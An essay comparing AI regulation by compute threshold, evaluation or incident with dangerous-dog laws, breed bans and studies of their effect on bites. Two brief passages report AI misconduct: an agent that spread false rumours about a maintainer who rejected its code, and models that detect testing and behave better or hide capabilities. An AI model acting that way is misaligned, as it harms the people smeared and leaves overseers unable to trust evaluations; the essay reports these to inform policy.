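# Regulating AI by model category or by demonstrated dangerous behaviour: what dangerous-dog laws show

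## Two ways to decide when a rule applies

The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, the main law in Great Britain on dogs that endanger people, contains two kinds of rule. One covers every dog of certain types, however gentle the animal. The other covers a dog of any type, but only after it has behaved in a way that puts someone at risk. Lawmakers face much the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI). They can place duties on every AI model above a certain size, or on a particular model after it has failed a safety test or caused harm. Dog law has used both approaches for decades and researchers have measured some of the results, so it offers evidence on a choice that lawmakers have only recently begun to make for AI.

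### The Dangerous Dogs Act

Section 1 prohibits five types of dog. Parliament named the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa in the Act, and let ministers add any other type that appears to them to be bred for fighting or to share the characteristics of types that are. Ministers added the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro within weeks. They did not use this power again until they added the XL Bully, a large, muscular dog related to the pit bull. England and Wales banned breeding, selling or giving away an XL Bully from 31 December 2023, and keeping one without a certificate of exemption from 1 February 2024. Scotland brought in its own version later that year.

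A dog with a certificate must wear a muzzle and stay on a lead in public. The 2023 order that set up the XL Bully scheme also required owners to insure, neuter and microchip their dogs. More than 57,000 owners registered before the deadline, according to the UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026). For those dogs, the "ban" is a licence with conditions, combined with an end to breeding.

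The Act refers to a "type" of dog, which is wider than a breed. *Dangerous Dog Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, cites a 1993 ruling that section 1 covers any dog with a substantial number of the prohibited breed's physical characteristics. Pedigree papers do not settle whether a dog is covered, and its behaviour is irrelevant. If prosecutors allege that a dog is of a banned type, the court presumes it is unless the owner proves otherwise. Prosecutors need not show that the owner knew the dog was of a banned type.

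Section 2 covers types of dog that section 1 does not list. If one of these types presents a serious danger to the public, ministers can make an order requiring owners to keep the dogs muzzled and on a lead, without banning them. Ministers must first consult experts on animal welfare, veterinary science and dog breeds, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the order.

Section 3, headed *Keeping dogs under proper control*, applies to dogs of every type. If a dog is dangerously out of control anywhere, its owner and whoever was in charge of it at the time both commit an offence. In England and Wales the maximum sentence is six months in prison if nobody is hurt, five years if the dog injures someone and 14 years if that person dies. There is an exception for a dog that threatens a trespasser in the home.

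An owner can be convicted even if the dog has not bitten anyone. The Act counts a dog as dangerously out of control whenever there are grounds for "reasonable apprehension" that it will injure someone. Having had no reason to expect such behaviour is no defence, according to the Crown Prosecution Service, which cites a 1994 case, *Bezzina*. But an injury does not prove the offence by itself. Prosecutors may have to consider, for example, whether someone provoked the dog.

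Courts apply both kinds of rule when they decide what to do with a dog after a conviction under section 1. The court must order the dog's destruction unless it is satisfied that the dog is no danger to the public. In deciding this, the court considers the dog's record of aggression and the owner's record of controlling it. But under section 4A (reprinted with the rest of the Act by the Animal Legal & Historical Center), a spared dog still needs a certificate of exemption, normally within two months, or it must be destroyed. An owner who persuades the court that a pit bull is harmless must therefore still muzzle it on every walk.

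### Category triggers and behaviour triggers

A rule's trigger is the condition that makes it apply. A *category trigger* applies a rule to every member of a class, whatever that member has done. Sections 1 and 2 work this way, and lawyers and researchers call laws that restrict dogs by breed or physical type *breed-specific legislation*. Faunalytics' *‘Dangerous’ Dogs* describes the presumption behind such laws that certain types are dangerous regardless of an individual dog's characteristics or past conduct.

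A *behaviour trigger* applies a rule to an individual because of what it did, in a test or in the world. Critics of breed bans tend to want more rules of this sort. The Kennel Club sums up this demand in *Dangerous dogs* with the slogan "deed not breed". It argues that breed-specific legislation overlooks what it considers the main cause of biting incidents, irresponsible owners who train their dogs to be aggressive or hardly train them at all.

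A rule based on behaviour can apply before or after anybody has been at risk, depending on whether it responds to behaviour in a test or in the world. An *evaluation trigger* applies the rule because of a test result, before any harm. For a dog, that would be a temperament test, in which an assessor exposes the animal to things such as strangers, noises or other dogs and records how it reacts. An *incident trigger* applies the rule after a harmful or nearly harmful event outside a test. Section 3 is a fairly sensitive incident trigger, since a lunge at a passer-by can be enough.

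The distinction is much older than 1991. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) sets out the common-law rules on liability for harm done by animals. The owner of a wild animal such as a bear is liable because of the dangers typical of its class, however that particular bear has behaved before. The owner of a domestic animal is liable without proof of carelessness only if they already knew of that animal's own "vicious propensity". Lawyers sometimes describe this as giving every dog one free bite. Under section 3, however, an owner can be convicted over a dog's first bite.

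### What AI rules count and test

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that these numbers, called parameters, sit in a fixed arrangement called an architecture, and that training means exposing the model to a great deal of data while a computer adjusts the parameters. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so neither its developers nor a regulator can tell just by looking at the numbers whether it could help someone break into a bank. They have to either rely on something they can count or test the model.

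Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which measures an amount of work rather than a speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations if it runs for a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about a thousand such chips would take a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

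There is some dispute about which operations to count in the total. After the main training run, developers usually refine a model with further rounds of training, which can improve it as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. Heim and Koessler would still leave these rounds out, because they normally take little compute and because other companies often repeat them on the same model, so a regulator would have to keep remeasuring.

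The main reason to count operations is that compute roughly tracks ability. Researchers have found scaling laws, which relate the compute used to train a model to how well it predicts data, and models that predict better tend to be able to do more. More able models can do more damage when misused, and people rely on them more heavily, which makes their failures more serious. The practical advantages probably matter just as much. Compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure. A compute threshold is hard to evade because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. Since compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small firms.

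Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for what models can do and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. They propose using it as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, then using tests to decide what precautions each one needs. LawAI, a group that researches law and AI, recommended a similar pairing of a category trigger with an evaluation trigger in its comments on a draft report for California. Heim and Koessler would let a developer drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, whereas under section 1 of the dog law a pit bull that passes its assessment and is exempted must still wear a muzzle.

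These tests are *capability evaluations*. A model's *capability* is what it can do when someone tries to get it to. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and score the results. They have to try hard to draw out its abilities, because otherwise they may miss one that a determined criminal would find.

*Propensity* is what a model tends to do unprompted or under ordinary instructions. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the legal scholar Jordi Weinstock describes an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, that offered some code to a software project. When the person running the project rejected the code, the agent spread false rumours about that person. Almost any modern language model can write a nasty rumour on request. The behaviour was alarming because, by Weinstock's account, nobody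 had requested one. A test of propensity might have revealed the problem, but a capability evaluation would have shown nothing unusual about this agent.

### How well the two fields match

With these terms in place, each kind of trigger in dog law has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Trigger | Dogs | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Belonging to a listed type | Using more than a set amount of training compute |
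| Evaluation | Failing a temperament test | Reaching a worrying result in a test of capability or propensity |
| Incident | Biting someone, or nearly doing so | Causing harm, or nearly doing so, outside a test |

The analogy is weakest for evaluations. A temperament test measures what a dog tends to do, so its counterpart is a test of a model's propensities. A capability evaluation is more like measuring the strength of the dog's jaw, which limits how bad a bite can be, but many dogs with powerful jaws never bite anyone. Capability matters more for AI than jaw strength does for dogs, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can ask it for help, and its own tendencies may then make little difference if its safeguards fail.

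A compute threshold also differs from a list of breeds because compute is a number, whereas a police officer judges a dog's type by eye and people can disagree about the answer. In that respect, the threshold is more like a weight limit.

A dog's bite is evidence mainly about that dog, but a company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, so a single incident may be evidence about all of them. Yet two copies can also differ in what they can do, because developers connect models to other software, or "scaffolding", that adds to their abilities. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives this as a reason not to regulate by model at all, and considers applying the rules to the developer instead. Similarly, a court can disqualify a person from having custody of any dog, which is close to what the Kennel Club's emphasis on bad owners would suggest.

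Several authors have compared AI with dogs, mostly to work out who should pay when an AI system causes harm. In 2010 Richard Kelley and colleagues, cited by Lior, suggested, by analogy with dangerous dogs, that bans or restrictions might suit dangerous robots. Hilyard Nichols, in *The First Byte Rule*, argues that courts should apply animal liability rules, particularly those for dogs, to AI. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 so that people who release an AI agent would be liable without proof of fault if they knew it belonged to a "dangerous species", for instance because it lacked safeguards. The paper accepts that an agent with no history of dangerous behaviour may give its user no warning.

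Weinstock sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and how firmly they are tied to a responsible owner, and names the four resulting categories Pomeranians, pitbulls, foxes and wolves. Weinstock assumes that pitbulls are more dangerous than Pomeranians. Dog researchers have tried to measure such differences between types of dog.

Lior rejects the comparison, arguing that nobody can tell a "wild" AI system from a "domesticated" one because software lacks the signs that separate a wolf from a spaniel and its reasoning is hidden. Lior adds that the distinction hardly matters, since both branches of animal law lead to liability without fault. That may be right about compensation after harm has happened. It does not apply to rules that require a muzzle or a safety test beforehand, because what triggers the rule determines whether anyone has to take the precaution.

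The Dangerous Dogs Act comes up in AI policy mainly as a warning. McDougall (2023), in *More Speed, Less Haste*, reports that British officials use it as shorthand for "misguided and badly built legislation", but the complaint is about laws passed in a panic, not about what triggers them. Research on whether dog laws reduce bites developed separately from research on AI policy, and comparing their evidence on each type of trigger appears to be new.

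### Two kinds of mistake

Any trigger will sometimes misclassify individuals. A *false positive* is a harmless individual that the rule covers, such as a placid pit bull that has to wear a muzzle all its life under section 1. Under a compute threshold, it would be a model that took an enormous amount of computing to train but turned out to have no dangerous abilities. A *false negative* is a dangerous individual that the rule misses. Section 1 misses the Labrador that will one day maul a child, and a compute threshold would miss a small model that is unusually good at hacking.

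Changing where a rule draws the line usually reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that in laws on the most capable AI models, a broad definition burdens fairly benign models and a narrow one misses risky ones. How much a false positive matters depends on what the rule requires. Including a harmless model is a modest burden if the company only has to notify a regulator and run some tests. A false positive is much more serious when the rule requires a family's dog to be destroyed.

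## The theory of regulating by proxy or by conduct

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar then at Harvard, defends laws that treat individuals according to the group they belong to, with pit bulls as one example. Breed bans burden harmless dogs by design, but Schauer disagrees with the many critics who think that settles the matter. Steven Shavell and Louis Kaplow used economics to study related questions. Shavell asked when the law should require precautions in advance and when it should make people pay for harm afterwards. Kaplow asked when lawmakers should specify what the law requires before people act and when they should leave that to the courts.

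### Schauer's defence of generalising

Some generalisations are false, such as "Capricorns are self-confident", an example in Harvard Gazette's *Schauer* (2003). Star signs predict nothing, so this gives nobody a reason to treat Capricorns differently. Other generalisations are true of a group but not of every member. In the draft chapter *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), Schauer argues that dangerous aggression is more common among pit bulls than among dogs in general, while granting that many pit bulls, "probably even most", are not dangerous. Insurers reason the same way when they charge every teenage male driver more.

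A rule like this produces errors, but Schauer points out that judging each case individually does too. Suppose a town wants a quiet park and bans all vehicles from it. The ban keeps out bicycles, which are quiet, and lets in loud radios. Officers who judged each object by its noise would do better in principle, but if they are biased or often wrong, the ban may produce fewer errors.

Schauer's other example is a real Massachusetts case. In 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road at night, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that route. The court would not let a jury consider the claim on that evidence. Yet it would almost certainly have let the jury hear a witness who had lost her glasses and thought she had read the company's name through fog and rain. Schauer argues that people trust evidence about the individual case over a statistic even when the statistic is more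 reliable.

Judging an individual also involves generalising. A council that orders a dog to be muzzled after one bite assumes that dogs that have bitten once are more likely to bite again, and a regulator that restricts a model because of its test score makes a similar assumption. If Schauer is right, category triggers and behaviour triggers differ only in degree. Both rely on a pattern to predict future behaviour, and lawmakers should ask which pattern predicts it better.

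The case for regulating by category is stronger where officials are careless or prejudiced. "Generalization disempowers individual discretion when discretion is not to be trusted," Schauer told the Harvard Gazette. But he does not think that a sound statistic always justifies a rule, or that the state must use every trait that predicts harm, regardless of the effect on other values.

Some of the unfairness comes from all-or-nothing decisions. If there is an 80% chance that a company's bus caused $1,000 of damage, a statistician might have the company pay $800, but a court awards either the full $1,000 or nothing. Safety rules can be more flexible, since they can require a muzzle or a test instead of a ban.

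The claim that pit bulls are unusually dangerous is disputed. The American Veterinary Medical Association's review *Dog bite risk and prevention* reports that controlled studies have not found pit bull types to be disproportionately dangerous. If that is right, a pit bull ban fails Schauer's test.

Even if the premise holds, lawmakers must choose among many true generalisations, and *Troublemakers* (Gladwell, 2006) argues that they choose badly when they single out pit bulls. The category is hard to define, since "pit bull" covers several breeds and Ontario's ban extends to any dog "substantially similar" to them. It is also unstable, because people who want an aggressive dog change breeds. Other traits may predict biting better. Gladwell cites a 1991 study in Denver that compared 178 dogs that had bitten with 178 that had not. The biters were 6.2 times as likely to be male as female and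 2.8 times as likely to be chained as unchained.

Gladwell's example of a better choice is the US Customs Service, which replaced a list of 43 suspicious traits with six broad questions, such as whether a traveller seemed nervous or told a story that did not make sense. Searches fell by about 75%, while successful seizures rose by 25%. Most of the new questions concerned what the traveller was doing or carrying, so the result is some evidence for judging by conduct.

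Gladwell's main case is less clear-cut. In 2005 three pit bulls and pit bull crosses attacked a two-year-old boy in Ottawa, and Ontario's legislature banned pit bulls five days later. The same dogs had attacked two other boys five weeks earlier. A court had ordered the owner to muzzle them outside the home, but the owner did not buy muzzles and apparently nobody from the city checked. Gladwell concludes that the city should have focused on negligent owners. The case also shows that a restriction triggered by an incident can apply as written and still fail to prevent the next attack if no one enforces it.

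Regulating by proxy also faces a moral objection. *Generalizing Disability*, a review of Schauer's book, cites the legal scholars Tussman and tenBroek, who thought it worse for a law to cover too many people than too few, because it then catches "the hapless victim of circumstance or association". They accepted classification in general but objected to categories that the evidence does not support and to those based on legally forbidden traits. The moral objection applies more strongly to a family with a gentle dog than to a company with a harmless model.

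### Shavell on paying for harm or preventing it

Schauer compares the errors that result from different ways of deciding. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, considers how the law affects people who have not yet harmed anyone and can still choose how careful to be. Liability works as an incident trigger because it makes people pay for harm after it happens. Safety regulation requires everyone to take precautions beforehand. For Shavell, the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

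Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out the mathematics, leaving running costs aside. Someone spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care minimises the total cost to society:

*x + p(x)h*

Liability gives people a weaker incentive than this. If the chance of being sued is *q* and the person's assets are *y*, they will instead minimise:

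*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since nobody can pay more than they have. Whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, people take too little care. Regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across the whole group, so it sets a single standard suited to the average member. That standard makes low-risk people take too much care and may let high-risk people take too little.

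In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on who caused it. The best single standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard if people have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance, but worse if they have $60,000 and a 50% chance. Where liability works tolerably well, the best policy combines it with a lower standard ($70 or $76 in the example), because fear of being sued will lead most of the riskier people to do more than the standard requires.

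An ordinary dog bite resembles the accidents that Shavell would leave mainly to liability, because the owner knows the dog better than the council does and the victim can often identify the owner. But many owners could not pay damages for a severe injury, which is a reason to require insurance, as the XL Bully scheme does.

An AI developer also knows its product better than the regulator does, which favours liability. But if someone used a model to cause a disaster, the damage could be far more than the developer could pay for, and the victim of a hack may never learn which model the hacker used. Shavell thinks problems like these favour regulation, and gives nuclear accidents and asbestos exposure as examples.

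The theory's main weakness is its assumption that somebody understands the danger. In Shavell's basic model, everyone knows exactly how much harm they could do. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the risk that they do not, which strengthens the case for regulation if they badly underestimate the danger. Neither version covers a danger that nobody understands, and a newly trained AI model may well pose one. The threat of a lawsuit does little to make a developer guard against something it cannot foresee, and a regulator who also cannot foresee it will not know what to require.

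### Kaplow on rules and standards

A regulator in that position might want to keep the law vague and let the courts fill in the details later. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses when this makes sense. A rule, such as a speed limit, gets its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards, as when a court decides whether someone was driving at a reasonable speed.

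Rules usually take more effort to write than standards, because lawmakers must work out the right answer in advance, but standards take more effort to use, because people have to guess what they mean and courts have to interpret them case by case. A rule is therefore more likely to be worth the effort of writing when the same situation comes up often, while a standard suits situations that are rare or varied. Rules also tend to guide behaviour better if people can easily find out what they require.

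Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question. A rule can take account of a dog's sex, training and history as well as its breed, so the complaint that rules cover too much or too little does not apply to every rule.

Either kind of trigger, category or behaviour, can therefore be written as a rule or a standard. A compute threshold is a category trigger and close to a pure rule, since developers can estimate before training whether they will cross it. Section 1 of the Dangerous Dogs Act is also a category trigger, but the owner of a crossbreed may not know whether the dog has enough of a pit bull's characteristics until a court decides, so in practice the section is partly a standard. "Dangerously out of control" is a behaviour trigger written as a standard. Parliament could turn it into a rule by requiring a muzzle for any dog that breaks a person's skin.

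Behavioural researchers object that economic analyses of this kind assume people respond rationally to the law. The owner of the Ottawa dogs, for example, ignored a clear order. This objection matters less for large AI companies, which employ lawyers to read the rules. The greater difficulty for AI is probably that rules go out of date quickly, so lawmakers have to keep rewriting them.

### A worked example

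A hypothetical population of 1,000 dogs or AI models helps show what makes one trigger better than the other. Twenty are dangerous, and each of those would cause three harmful events without intervention, for a total of 60. The other 980 would cause none. Lawmakers can identify a category of 100 dogs or models that includes 12 of the dangerous ones.

Banning the category prevents 36 of the 60 events and burdens 88 harmless subjects. An incident rule that stops each dangerous subject after its first event does better, preventing 40 events and burdening no harmless subjects.

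Now suppose each dangerous subject would cause only one event. The ban prevents 12 of the 20 events, but the incident rule prevents none, because it acts only after a subject's first event. The ban prevents 60% of events however many each dangerous subject would cause, while the share prevented by the incident rule rises with that number. The two rules prevent the same number of events when dangerous subjects would cause an average of two and a half each.

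The severity of each event matters too. If each dangerous subject would cause three events, and the first of these does over a third more harm than each of the others, the ban prevents more harm overall than regulating by conduct.

An evaluation trigger can apply before the first event, but tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous subjects and wrongly fails 5% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens if regulators test all subjects or only those in the category.

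| Rule | Prevented, if three events each | Prevented, if one event each | Harmless subjects restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the category | 36 of 60 | 12 of 20 | 88 |
| Act after a first event | 40 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Test everyone | 48 of 60 | 16 of 20 | 49 |
| Test only the category | about 29 of 60 | about 10 of 20 | about 4 |
| Test only the category, and act after a first event | about 50 of 60 | about 10 of 20 | about 4 |

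Testing everyone does well in this example only because the test is accurate. A test that caught half of the dangerous subjects and wrongly failed 10% of the harmless ones would prevent 30 of 60 events and restrict 98 harmless subjects, which is worse than the ban on both counts. The category is also a crude test, which catches 60% of dangerous subjects and wrongly flags 9% of harmless ones. An evaluation is clearly more accurate than the category only if it improves on both figures.

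Heim and Koessler propose using compute to select which AI models to test. This corresponds to testing only the subjects in the category. In the example, it requires 900 fewer tests and spares nearly all the harmless subjects, but it misses the eight dangerous ones outside the category. Adding an incident rule makes up for much of that if dangerous subjects cause more than one event.

The example favours the incident rule by assuming that only dangerous subjects cause events, although a placid dog may bite someone who torments it. It also assumes that restrictions always work after a first event, which they did not in Ottawa. But it leaves out deterrence, which Shavell studied. An owner who fears a fine may take care to prevent the first bite.

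### How much harm a group accounts for

Lawmakers do not know how many dangerous dogs a category contains, but they can estimate how much harm the category accounts for. Epidemiologists use the *attributable fraction* for this, which is the share of all harm that would disappear if a group's extra risk were removed.

Say an ordinary dog has a risk *r* of seriously injuring someone in a given year. A group that makes up a share *p* of all dogs has a risk *RR* times as high, where *RR* stands for relative risk. The average risk across all dogs is then:

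*(1 − p)r + p · RR · r = r(1 + p(RR − 1))*

If the group became no riskier than other dogs, the average would fall to *r*. Dividing the size of that fall by the original average gives the attributable fraction:

*p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))*

For a group that makes up 1% of dogs and has five times the ordinary risk, even a perfectly enforced ban could remove at most about 3.8% of the total risk (0.04 divided by 1.04) if owners replaced the banned dogs with ordinary ones. If they got no new dogs, the figure would be about 4.8%.

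A much higher relative risk raises the attributable fraction. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), an article on Schauer's book, put pit bulls at 1% of American dogs but 20 of 28 recorded deaths. Those figures imply a relative risk of nearly 250 and an attributable fraction of about 71%. But the result varies greatly with the period. In Gladwell's list of dogs involved in fatal attacks in 1995 and 1996, only four of the 28 were pit bulls. If pit bulls also made up 1% of dogs in those years, the attributable fraction was about 13%.

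Errors in counting the dog population make little difference to this calculation. If pit bulls were 5% of dogs instead of 1%, 20 deaths out of 28 would still give an attributable fraction of about 70%. Mistaken breed labels matter much more. If half of those 20 dogs were not pit bulls, the fraction would drop to about 35%.

Such mistakes are plausible. The *Breed Specific Legislation Position Statement* (2019) from AVSAB, an American society of veterinary behaviour specialists, discusses a study of 238 fatal dog attacks between 1979 and 1998. Over half reportedly involved pit bull types or Rottweilers, but the breed labels usually came from media reports that researchers could not always confirm.

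A ban can also remove a large share of the harm and still affect many dogs for each injury it prevents. In 2010 Gary Patronek and colleagues proposed a measure of this, the "number needed to ban". They adapted it from medicine, where the number needed to treat is how many patients must receive a treatment for one to benefit. The number needed to ban is one divided by the risk that a ban removes per dog.

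Suppose that one ordinary dog in 10,000 puts someone in hospital each year, compared with five in 10,000 in the banned group. Replacing a banned dog with an ordinary one lowers the yearly risk by four in 10,000, so a town must ban 2,500 dogs to prevent one hospital admission in a year. Deaths are much rarer. If one ordinary dog in a million kills someone each year and the relative risk is again five, the attributable fraction stays the same but the number needed to ban rises to 250,000.

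These numbers make bans look wasteful, but they cover only one year, and a dog may live for ten or more. Whether a ban is worthwhile also depends on what it involves. Many people might accept muzzling 2,500 dogs to keep one child out of hospital, but few would accept killing them.

### Where dogs and AI differ

Nearly every quantity in these calculations is different for AI models. The most important is probably the severity of the first event. A dog's first attack may kill a child, but people fear that a single event involving the most capable AI models could kill a thousand people. This favours category and evaluation triggers, which can apply before any harm occurs. An incident trigger may be enough for the many AI failures that are much smaller, such as the false rumours that Weinstock's agent spread about a programmer.

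A flawed AI model may make the same small mistake in thousands of conversations, whereas a dog has far fewer chances to bite. In the worked example, raising the number of events per dangerous subject from three to 1,000 lets the incident rule prevent 99.9% of them. This repetition favours incident triggers, as long as somebody notices the first event and acts quickly.

An incident involving one copy of an AI model is evidence about the other copies, which favours incident triggers. But thousands of copies can fail at almost the same time, before anyone has reacted to the first failure. If the developer has published the model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies, so such models need testing before release.

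Incident triggers also achieve more when the responsible person has more control. Owners can train a dog and keep it on a lead, but they cannot change its temperament. A developer can retrain a model, or withdraw it if it runs on the developer's own computers. This favours liability and incident triggers, because the company that faces the penalty can fix the cause. The same control weakens category triggers, because a developer can design a model to fall just under a threshold.

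Individual testing is more practical for the AI models trained with the most compute than for dogs, because there are fewer of them. Britain alone has millions of dogs, and giving each a temperament test would be very expensive. Few companies can afford to train a model above a high compute threshold, so regulators could plausibly test every such model.

But a category is harder to justify when there are few incidents to study. Researchers still disagree about pit bulls even with hundreds of deaths to study, including 256 fatal attacks in the United States between 2000 and 2009, according to AVSAB. There is no comparable record of disasters caused by AI models above and below 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A compute threshold is therefore based on the general link between compute and ability, without the measured difference in risk that Schauer's argument requires.

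Unlike a dog in a temperament test, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or hide what it can do. This favours triggers that do not depend on test behaviour, such as training compute or a real-world incident.

Rapid change, however, counts against fixed categories. The dog breeds involved in fatal attacks change over years. Randall Lockwood, a dog-bite expert whom Gladwell interviewed, had not seen a death involving a Doberman for decades, although such deaths were quite common in the 1970s. AI developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute, so a compute threshold can start to miss dangerous models soon after lawmakers set it. A test measures what a model can do regardless of how much compute went into it, but evaluators have to keep writing harder tests as models improve.

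## Did breed bans reduce bites and deaths?

Studies of breed bans in Spain, Denmark, Canada, the United States and elsewhere have mostly counted people treated for bites, and most found no measurable fall. The best evidence of a benefit comes from Winnipeg, where hospital admissions for dog bites fell relative to another Canadian city after a ban on pit bulls. But several of the studies could easily have missed a modest effect, and they counted injuries rather than deaths. Britain's XL Bully ban followed a sharp rise in deaths, and it is too early to tell whether the ban has reduced them.

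### Counting bites before and after a law

The simplest test is to compare the number of bites before and after a law. Klaassen and colleagues did this for the Dangerous Dogs Act in one urban accident and emergency department. They counted patients with bites for three months before the Act took effect and for three months two years later, and found little change. Rosado, García-Belenguer and colleagues point out in *Spanish Dangerous Animals Act* that such short counts in a single hospital could not have revealed much. Their own study covers a much longer period in Aragón, a region of north-eastern Spain with 1.2 million people.

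In 1999 Spain passed an act setting general rules meant to promote responsible ownership, and a 2002 decree added a list of eight breeds, including the pit bull terrier, the Rottweiler and the Akita. Rosado and colleagues studied bites that health centres reported to the regional authorities between 1995 and 2004. In towns and villages the yearly rate was 71.8 bites per 100,000 people before the 1999 act and 73.0 after it. In and around the regional capital the rate fell from 18.6 to 9.3.

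The large fall in the capital could be due to chance, because the rate there varied so much from year to year. The researchers also had no figures from the capital for the first years of the study. The rural figures were steadier, and their standard errors of 3.8 and 3.3 make a fall of more than about 15% unlikely. The researchers tested the years with only general rules separately from the years with a breed list, and neither set of rules had a significant effect.

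The simplest explanation for the lack of a visible benefit is that the listed breeds caused few of the bites. They and their crosses made up 4.2% of registered dogs in the main towns and 5.3% of the biting dogs whose breed was on record (12 of 228). Removing every one of them would have prevented about one bite in 19, too few to stand out from ordinary variation. The German shepherd, which was not on the list, was the only breed that bit significantly more often than its numbers would suggest. A sharp rise in the number of dogs just before the act could also have hidden a benefit, as could an increase in reporting if the law had made people more aware of the problem.

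Results from neighbouring Catalonia were more encouraging. Villalbí and colleagues found that hospital admissions for dog bites there fell from about 1.8 to 1.1 per 100,000 people between the late 1990s and 2008. Catalonia had tightened both its general rules on dog ownership and its rules on particular breeds, so nobody can tell which helped, if either did. Ó Súilleabháin's study of Irish hospital admissions from 1998 to 2013 found little sign of a benefit, according to *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018).

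Nilson and colleagues object to simple before-and-after comparisons because these assume that nothing else was changing the number of bites. Injury rates often fall over time anyway, and that decline is then mistaken for an effect of the law. If bites were already rising, a law that reduced them can appear to have had no effect.

### Allowing for trends in Denmark

Denmark banned 13 breeds in mid-2010. Nilson and colleagues report that owners of pit bulls and tosas had to have them put down. Existing owners of the other breeds could keep their dogs, but had to muzzle them and keep them on a lead in public. If the law worked, bites in public should therefore have dropped at once, and bites in homes and other private places should have fallen slowly as the banned dogs died.

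To test whether Denmark's breed ban reduced bites, researchers examined 2,622 dog bites treated at the emergency department in Odense between January 2002 and mid-2015. Bites fell by 15%, from an average of 102.8 every six months before the law to 87.4 after it. However, most of the drop was in private places, where the law should have made less difference.

They then fitted a statistical model to the bites before the law, used it to forecast bites without the law, and compared the forecast with what happened.

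| | Private places | Public places |
|---|---|---|
| Average bites in six months, before | 74.7 | 28.2 |
| Average bites in six months, after | 61.0 | 26.4 |
| Simple change | −18% | −6% |
| Change after allowing for trends | −7.5% | +21.6% |
| 95% uncertainty interval for that change | −49% to +56% | −36% to +105% |

Neither adjusted change is statistically significant. The intervals are so wide that the law might have almost halved bites in private places or increased them by half. Nilson and colleagues conclude that the law seems to have had no effect, but their figures are about as consistent with a law that reduced bites as with one that didn't.

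The researchers also calculated how many years of data a simple before-and-after comparison would need to detect a fall in bites in public and private places. A 30% fall would take two years for one kind of place and five for the other, while a 10% fall would take 20 years for one and 54 for the other. The paper gives the 54 years to private places, but that figure almost certainly belongs to public places, where bites are rarer. The study covered thirteen and a half years, which is too short to detect a 10% fall this way in either kind of place. Allowing for trends makes small effects even harder to detect.

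The study had no comparison city, the hospital did not record breeds, and many of the banned dogs were probably still alive when the study ended. But it did show a weakness in the law's design. Owners did not have to muzzle their dogs in private places, where about 72% of the bites happened.

### Comparing places with and without bans

Comparing places with and without bans can account for trends more directly, because a trend that affects everywhere will also appear where there is no ban. The Canadian province of Manitoba suits this comparison well because its municipalities make their own dog laws. Winnipeg banned pit bulls in 1990, and by 2006 at least 15 smaller places in the province also had bans. Researchers examined 838 hospital admissions for dog bites across Manitoba between 1984 and 2006.

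Hospital admissions for dog bites in Manitoba were 2.84 a year per 100,000 people in places and years with a breed ban, and 3.47 in those without. This 18% difference is weaker evidence for bans than it looks, because most people under a ban lived in Winnipeg, and city dwellers were less likely than country people to be admitted for a bite, whatever the law. The researchers found no significant change when they looked only at places that introduced bans.

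Comparing Winnipeg with Brandon, the province's second-largest city, avoids the difference between town and country. Winnipeg's admission rate was 1.29 times Brandon's before the ban and 1.10 times afterwards, a relative fall of about 15%. Among people under 20, the ratio fell 28%, from 1.28 to 0.92. People receive preventive rabies treatment after bites of every severity and from many kinds of animal, so a pit bull ban should hardly affect how often it is given. Its use did not fall in Winnipeg relative to Brandon, which makes it less likely that people in Winnipeg had started to avoid animals or stopped seeking treatment.

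The comparison covers only two cities, though, so anything else that changed in just one of them after 1990 would look like an effect of the ban. The test of statistical significance does not account for this. The researchers also did not measure how strictly Winnipeg enforced the ban or how much it reduced the number of pit bulls. In 1994, Brandon brought in a dangerous-dog law that did not mention breeds. If that law reduced bites, the comparison understates the effect of Winnipeg's ban.

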